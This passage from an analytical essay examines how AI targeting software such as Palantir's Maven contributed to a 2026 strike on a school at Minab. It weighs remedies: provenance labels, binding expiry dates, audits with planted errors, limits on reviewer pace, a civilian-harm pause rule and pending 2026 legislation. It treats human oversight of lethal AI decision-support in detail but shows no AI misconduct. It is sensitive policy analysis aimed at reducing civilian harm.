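Even a successful prosecution over Minab would not correct other outdated records in the database. Since the strike, US Central Command (CENTCOM) has tightened its procedures, and Palantir has helped to add checks to Maven. Lawmakers, researchers and campaigners have proposed other changes, many of which need more people, though perhaps fewer than one might expect. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS finding that after three weeks the US campaign in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. If one person could check a target in half an hour, 25 people working ten-hour days could check 500 a day.

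### Labels that stay with the data

A label that stays with each item could give the date of collection, the name of whoever made the attribution, how sure that person was, and a link to the original recording. Software could then count three reports based on one call as a single source. Such a label could have kept Anton's case from being reduced to "Anton, 0.88". In the ship case, it could have shown commanders that the cargo claim came from a chatbot.

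Software can fill in dates and links, but a person has to explain an attribution, which might add a few minutes per item. Old data is harder to label because staff may not remember where it came from. They could mark it "origin unknown" and keep it out of target proposals until someone finds better evidence. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's labels and the OpenCTI platform show that such labeling is practical, but not that it prevents wrong strikes.

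The Pentagon could require these labels when it buys software. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well its purchasing rules cover such needs. They followed two hypothetical programs, one AI and one ordinary software, through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. The rules covered cybersecurity and staged delivery well but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's history or deciding when to retrain it.

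Controls on provenance and human oversight are mostly in supplementary documents, so each program office has to work out how to apply them. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the existing process. Some offices may do better in practice than the documents Lugo and Davis studied suggest. Contracts would also need to cover incoming intelligence, because a program could keep perfect records of its training data and still display a phone attribution without its date.

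### Corrections that reach the target list

The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school had no effect because the tool that held it had no link to the target database. Some targeting experts hope that connecting such systems will reduce errors, according to The Decoder.

A useful link could let any analyst mark a target record "disputed" without needing to let them all rewrite it. The mark would keep the target off strike lists until the responsible producer answered. A careless mark might protect a real missile depot for a while, so the producer would need a deadline. The existing vetting schedule, which allows ten working days normally and 48 hours or less in a crisis, would be a reasonable model.

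Linking databases is slow and expensive, as the years of delay to the Defense Intelligence Agency's new system show. A smaller step would be a program that searches analysts' notes every night for the coordinates of listed targets and sends any matches to the people who maintain the records. Security rules might keep the program out of some databases.

Links also spread mistakes. If one database lists the wrong owner for a phone, a link can copy that name into five others. A later correction has to reach all five, and staff can be sure it has only if each copy is still labeled with its source.

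### Expiry dates that block a strike

Before the Minab strike, senior officers could approve targets despite warnings that the records were old. With a binding expiry date, the software would have kept an expired target off the strike list until somebody rechecked it.

Rechecking fixed targets takes few analysts if a command does it continually. Suppose a command has 10,000 fixed targets and rechecks each one once a year. At half an hour each, the work takes 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts. If the command leaves all 10,000 until the week before a war, it needs 125 analysts working 40 hours each.

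A reviewer can put a new date on a record without learning anything new. Several reviews left the Minab record unchanged, and each could have reset an expiry date. A recheck should count only if the reviewer adds evidence that wasn't in the file, such as a recent image or a public map, and states what it shows about the building's use.

Commanders will need some exceptions. The software could allow an exception if an officer enters a name and a reason for each target. This is slower than approving a thousand old records at once, and it leaves investigators something to examine.

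### The checks added to Maven after Minab

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out anything odd or contradictory in it, and help analysts work out whether soldiers or civilians use a building. The military has also brought in more public information about what civilians are doing, and it has tightened its rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

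These changes resemble a proposal that The Decoder describes, in which software would compare target records with services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. This could save analysts a lot of time. Suppose that two of 1,000 listed buildings are really schools or clinics, and that the software catches 90 percent of such errors but also flags 5 percent of the correct records. It would flag about 52 buildings. If each check takes an hour, five analysts could review those in one long day, but they would need 20 days to review all 1,000.

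We don't know how close Maven comes to those invented percentages. The Yeshiva World gives no error rates for the new checks, and reports that some defense officials and outside experts still worry that old data could cause deadly mistakes. The checks also need computing power cleared for secret material. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges at the conference that Harper covered.

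TIME reported in November that Palantir now promotes its technology as a way to protect civilians. Maven's map, for example, uses blue outlines to mark schools, hospitals and other places on the no-strike list, but it doesn't mark a school that is missing from the list. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in its early years in Somalia. The new checks might do better, and the military could find out by testing them on old target files with known errors.

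### Does a machine check count as vetting?

Software can do part of the vetting if it brings in information that the file lacks. If it only rereads the file, it may find a missing date or a contradiction, but it will tend to confirm an error that nothing else in the file contradicts.

| Machine check | Does it add information? | Likely effect at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the record | No | Warned of old data, but commanders bypassed the warnings |
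| Record against other entries in the same database | Very little | Would probably have confirmed a naval facility |
| Record against recent images | Yes | Could have found the playground and new entrances |
| Record against public maps and websites | Yes | Would probably have found the school's name |

Public sources can be wrong too. An army that knows its enemy relies on online maps could register a weapons depot as a school. When public sources contradict the intelligence, the system should therefore send the target to an analyst, who can look for children in the yard or check whether the school has teachers and a telephone number.

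The new checks are much more useful for buildings than for people. No public map shows who is carrying a phone, and a second program that reads the same call records as the first will probably repeat its mistake. To find out that Pavel has Anton's phone, somebody needs a recent recording, a photograph or a source who knows the brothers.

Even a successful check may help only one user, because Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven shows that a building is a school but nobody tells the responsible producer, another command can still find the building listed as a naval facility.

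### Random samples and planted errors

A command can't know whether any of these remedies work unless it measures its error rate. The Israeli army did check Lavender early on, but that check couldn't show how accurate the list was after officers lowered the threshold.

A better audit would use analysts who don't answer to the targeting staff and can't see the software's score. They would investigate each case from the original evidence, apply a strict definition of a lawful target, and repeat the audit whenever the threshold, data or location changed.

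Measuring a low error rate takes a large sample. If analysts check 300 random records and find no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence), or ten wrong targets in 1,000. To show that fewer than one record in 500 is wrong, they would have to check about 1,500 without finding an error. At an hour per record, that would take ten analysts nearly four weeks, so it should be done in peacetime.

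Staff could also test the reviewers by planting files with known errors in their queue. If reviewers approve eight of ten planted files, more approvals by the same people won't make the list much safer. Somebody would have to remove the planted files before the list went further.

According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a bill that would require the Pentagon to show that certain systems using force make no more errors than trained operators. The test applied to exceptions from a ban on some autonomous weapons. The Senate's defense bill adopted the ban without the exceptions, and apparently without the test. Slotkin's test wouldn't have covered Maven, but early versions of Maven would have failed a similar one. They identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent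 for human analysts.

### Limits on targets per reviewer

A limit on how many targets one person may review would rule out 20-second approvals. Human Rights Watch has asked governments to keep the pace manageable for users. Just Security, however, found that none of the bills in Congress dealt with pace. The table shows how many reviewers a command would need if each worked ten hours a day.

| Time per target | 400 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
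|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 50 |
| 2 hours | 80 | 200 |

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 soldiers with Maven could do the work of a targeting cell that once had more than 2,000 staff. If the military assigned a tenth of the staff this frees to checking, it could give each of 1,000 targets two hours. This comparison is rough, because people who once moved data between systems may not know how to investigate a phone or a building, and targeting specialists are scarce. The military has also cut the staff who work to reduce civilian harm (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*).

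A commander could meet the limit by assigning untrained reviewers, or by giving trained ones only the software's summary. The limit therefore has to come with access to the original evidence. It also works only if targets that nobody has reviewed stay off the list, so the number of trained reviewers sets the pace of planned strikes.

### A pause after serious civilian harm

Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation. Hudson compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than agreed, its developers stop releasing new versions until they fix the problem.

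According to Hudson's summary, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that armies review operations afterward and retest or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

Pausing all use of Maven would have serious drawbacks. Staff also use its map to follow enemy forces, and they might make other mistakes if they returned to slower manual methods mid-war. An enemy could also fake evidence of civilian deaths to trigger a pause.

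A narrower pause would have been easier to justify after Minab. By March 5, an initial inquiry had pointed to US forces, and the military could have stopped attacking fixed buildings with expired records until it had checked them, while continuing to attack launchers and other confirmed military equipment. US forces struck roughly 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 10,000 of them after March 5. We don't know how many of those 10,000 had expired records.

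Such a rule also works only if someone discovers the harm. The officers who used Lavender said the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants, and a force that doesn't check for civilian deaths will rarely have to pause.

### What the law required by December 2026

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These requirements could improve the software without making anybody check the intelligence behind a particular target. Meanwhile, under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give all its staff access to leading models.

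In 2026, lawmakers proposed more specific rules. The table covers the proposals most relevant to targeting, as Just Security and NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* describe them.

| Proposal | Main requirements | What it would do for the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defense bill, summer version | Commanders can supervise and stop a system; staff learn to question its output; the Pentagon tests systems realistically and records failures | Tests the system, but not the evidence for each target |
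| House defense bill, summer version | The policy on autonomous weapons also covers software that influences decisions to use force; decisions must be traceable | Could reach target files, depending on how the Pentagon writes the policy |
| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Senior officials approve high-risk uses such as lethal targeting; people review uncertain or unusual results | Catches doubtful results, but not confident mistakes |
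| Senator Mark Kelly's bill | The military keeps records of targeting decisions | Helps investigators after a strike |

The House provision comes closest to filling the gap that left Maven outside the weapons directive. The committee's wording includes target development and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark, a defense analyst, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said a conventional planning team has many specialists who can check one another, but it is hard to follow how an AI system reached its result.

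Just Security mainly criticizes lawmakers for focusing on the final decision to use force and doing little about errors that enter while staff develop a target. The Senate bills also don't require reviews after strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm.

None of the 2026 proposals had become law by December 8. That day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the 2027 defense act, and the House released its own. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two texts still differed. Negotiators can rewrite or drop provisions from the summer versions, so the table shows what lawmakers wanted rather than what the Pentagon must do.

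Former officers disagree about how much Congress should prescribe. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that restrictions will remain after the software has improved. Jack Shanahan, Maven's former director, said that after 36 years in uniform he understood the wish to be left alone, but that the military shouldn't rely only on Pentagon policy (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*). Policy is easier to update than a law but easier to abandon, as the cuts to civilian-protection staff showed.

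### When slower checks cost lives

The main military objection to such vetting is that delay can kill people. A launcher may fire or drive away while analysts discuss it, and an army that loses the chance to strike first may lose many of its own soldiers. Supporters of Maven say it helped prioritize strikes that weakened Iran's ability to retaliate early in the war, according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. Al-Monitor reports that one speaker at a Palantir event argued that cutting the time from detection to attack from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

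The war gives this last claim little support. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This evidence doesn't show that a slower campaign would have gone better or answer the narrower point about launchers.

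For launchers, the objection is often right. Suppose a launcher has a 30 percent chance of firing within the hour and would kill ten people. Waiting an hour then leads to three deaths on average. If there is a 2 percent chance that the object is a truck carrying four civilians, even a perfect check would save an average of only 0.08 lives.

The calculation is different for an old naval building. Suppose that waiting a day gives the enemy a 1 percent chance to use it in an attack that kills ten people, an average loss of 0.1 lives. If one such record in 500 is really a school with 150 people inside, a check that finds the mistake saves an average of 0.3 lives per record. Checking first is better even though 499 of the 500 records are correct. The answer could change if recent intelligence showed missiles in the building ready for launch.

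Most planned targets are more like the naval building, and staff can check them before a war or while other strikes are under way. This also preserves surprise, because an analyst can study a satellite image without the enemy knowing. Urgent targets need a shorter check based on what the object is doing now: whether live video shows a launcher, whether people are nearby, and whether the place is on the no-strike list. Staff can prepare by mapping schools, clinics and crowded areas in advance. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a Pentagon program from 2022 called for real-time mapping of civilians, but the administration ended it in 2025.

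A suspected militant who has gone home for the night falls somewhere in between. He may be hard to find again, but unless there is evidence that he is about to attack, the army usually has time to check whether it has identified the right man.

Officers under pressure will be tempted to call every target urgent. The software could require them to record what would happen if they waited, and auditors could compare those entries with what the staff knew at the time. If half of a day's "urgent" targets were buildings that had stood for ten years, the auditors would know that officers were using the exception to avoid the check.
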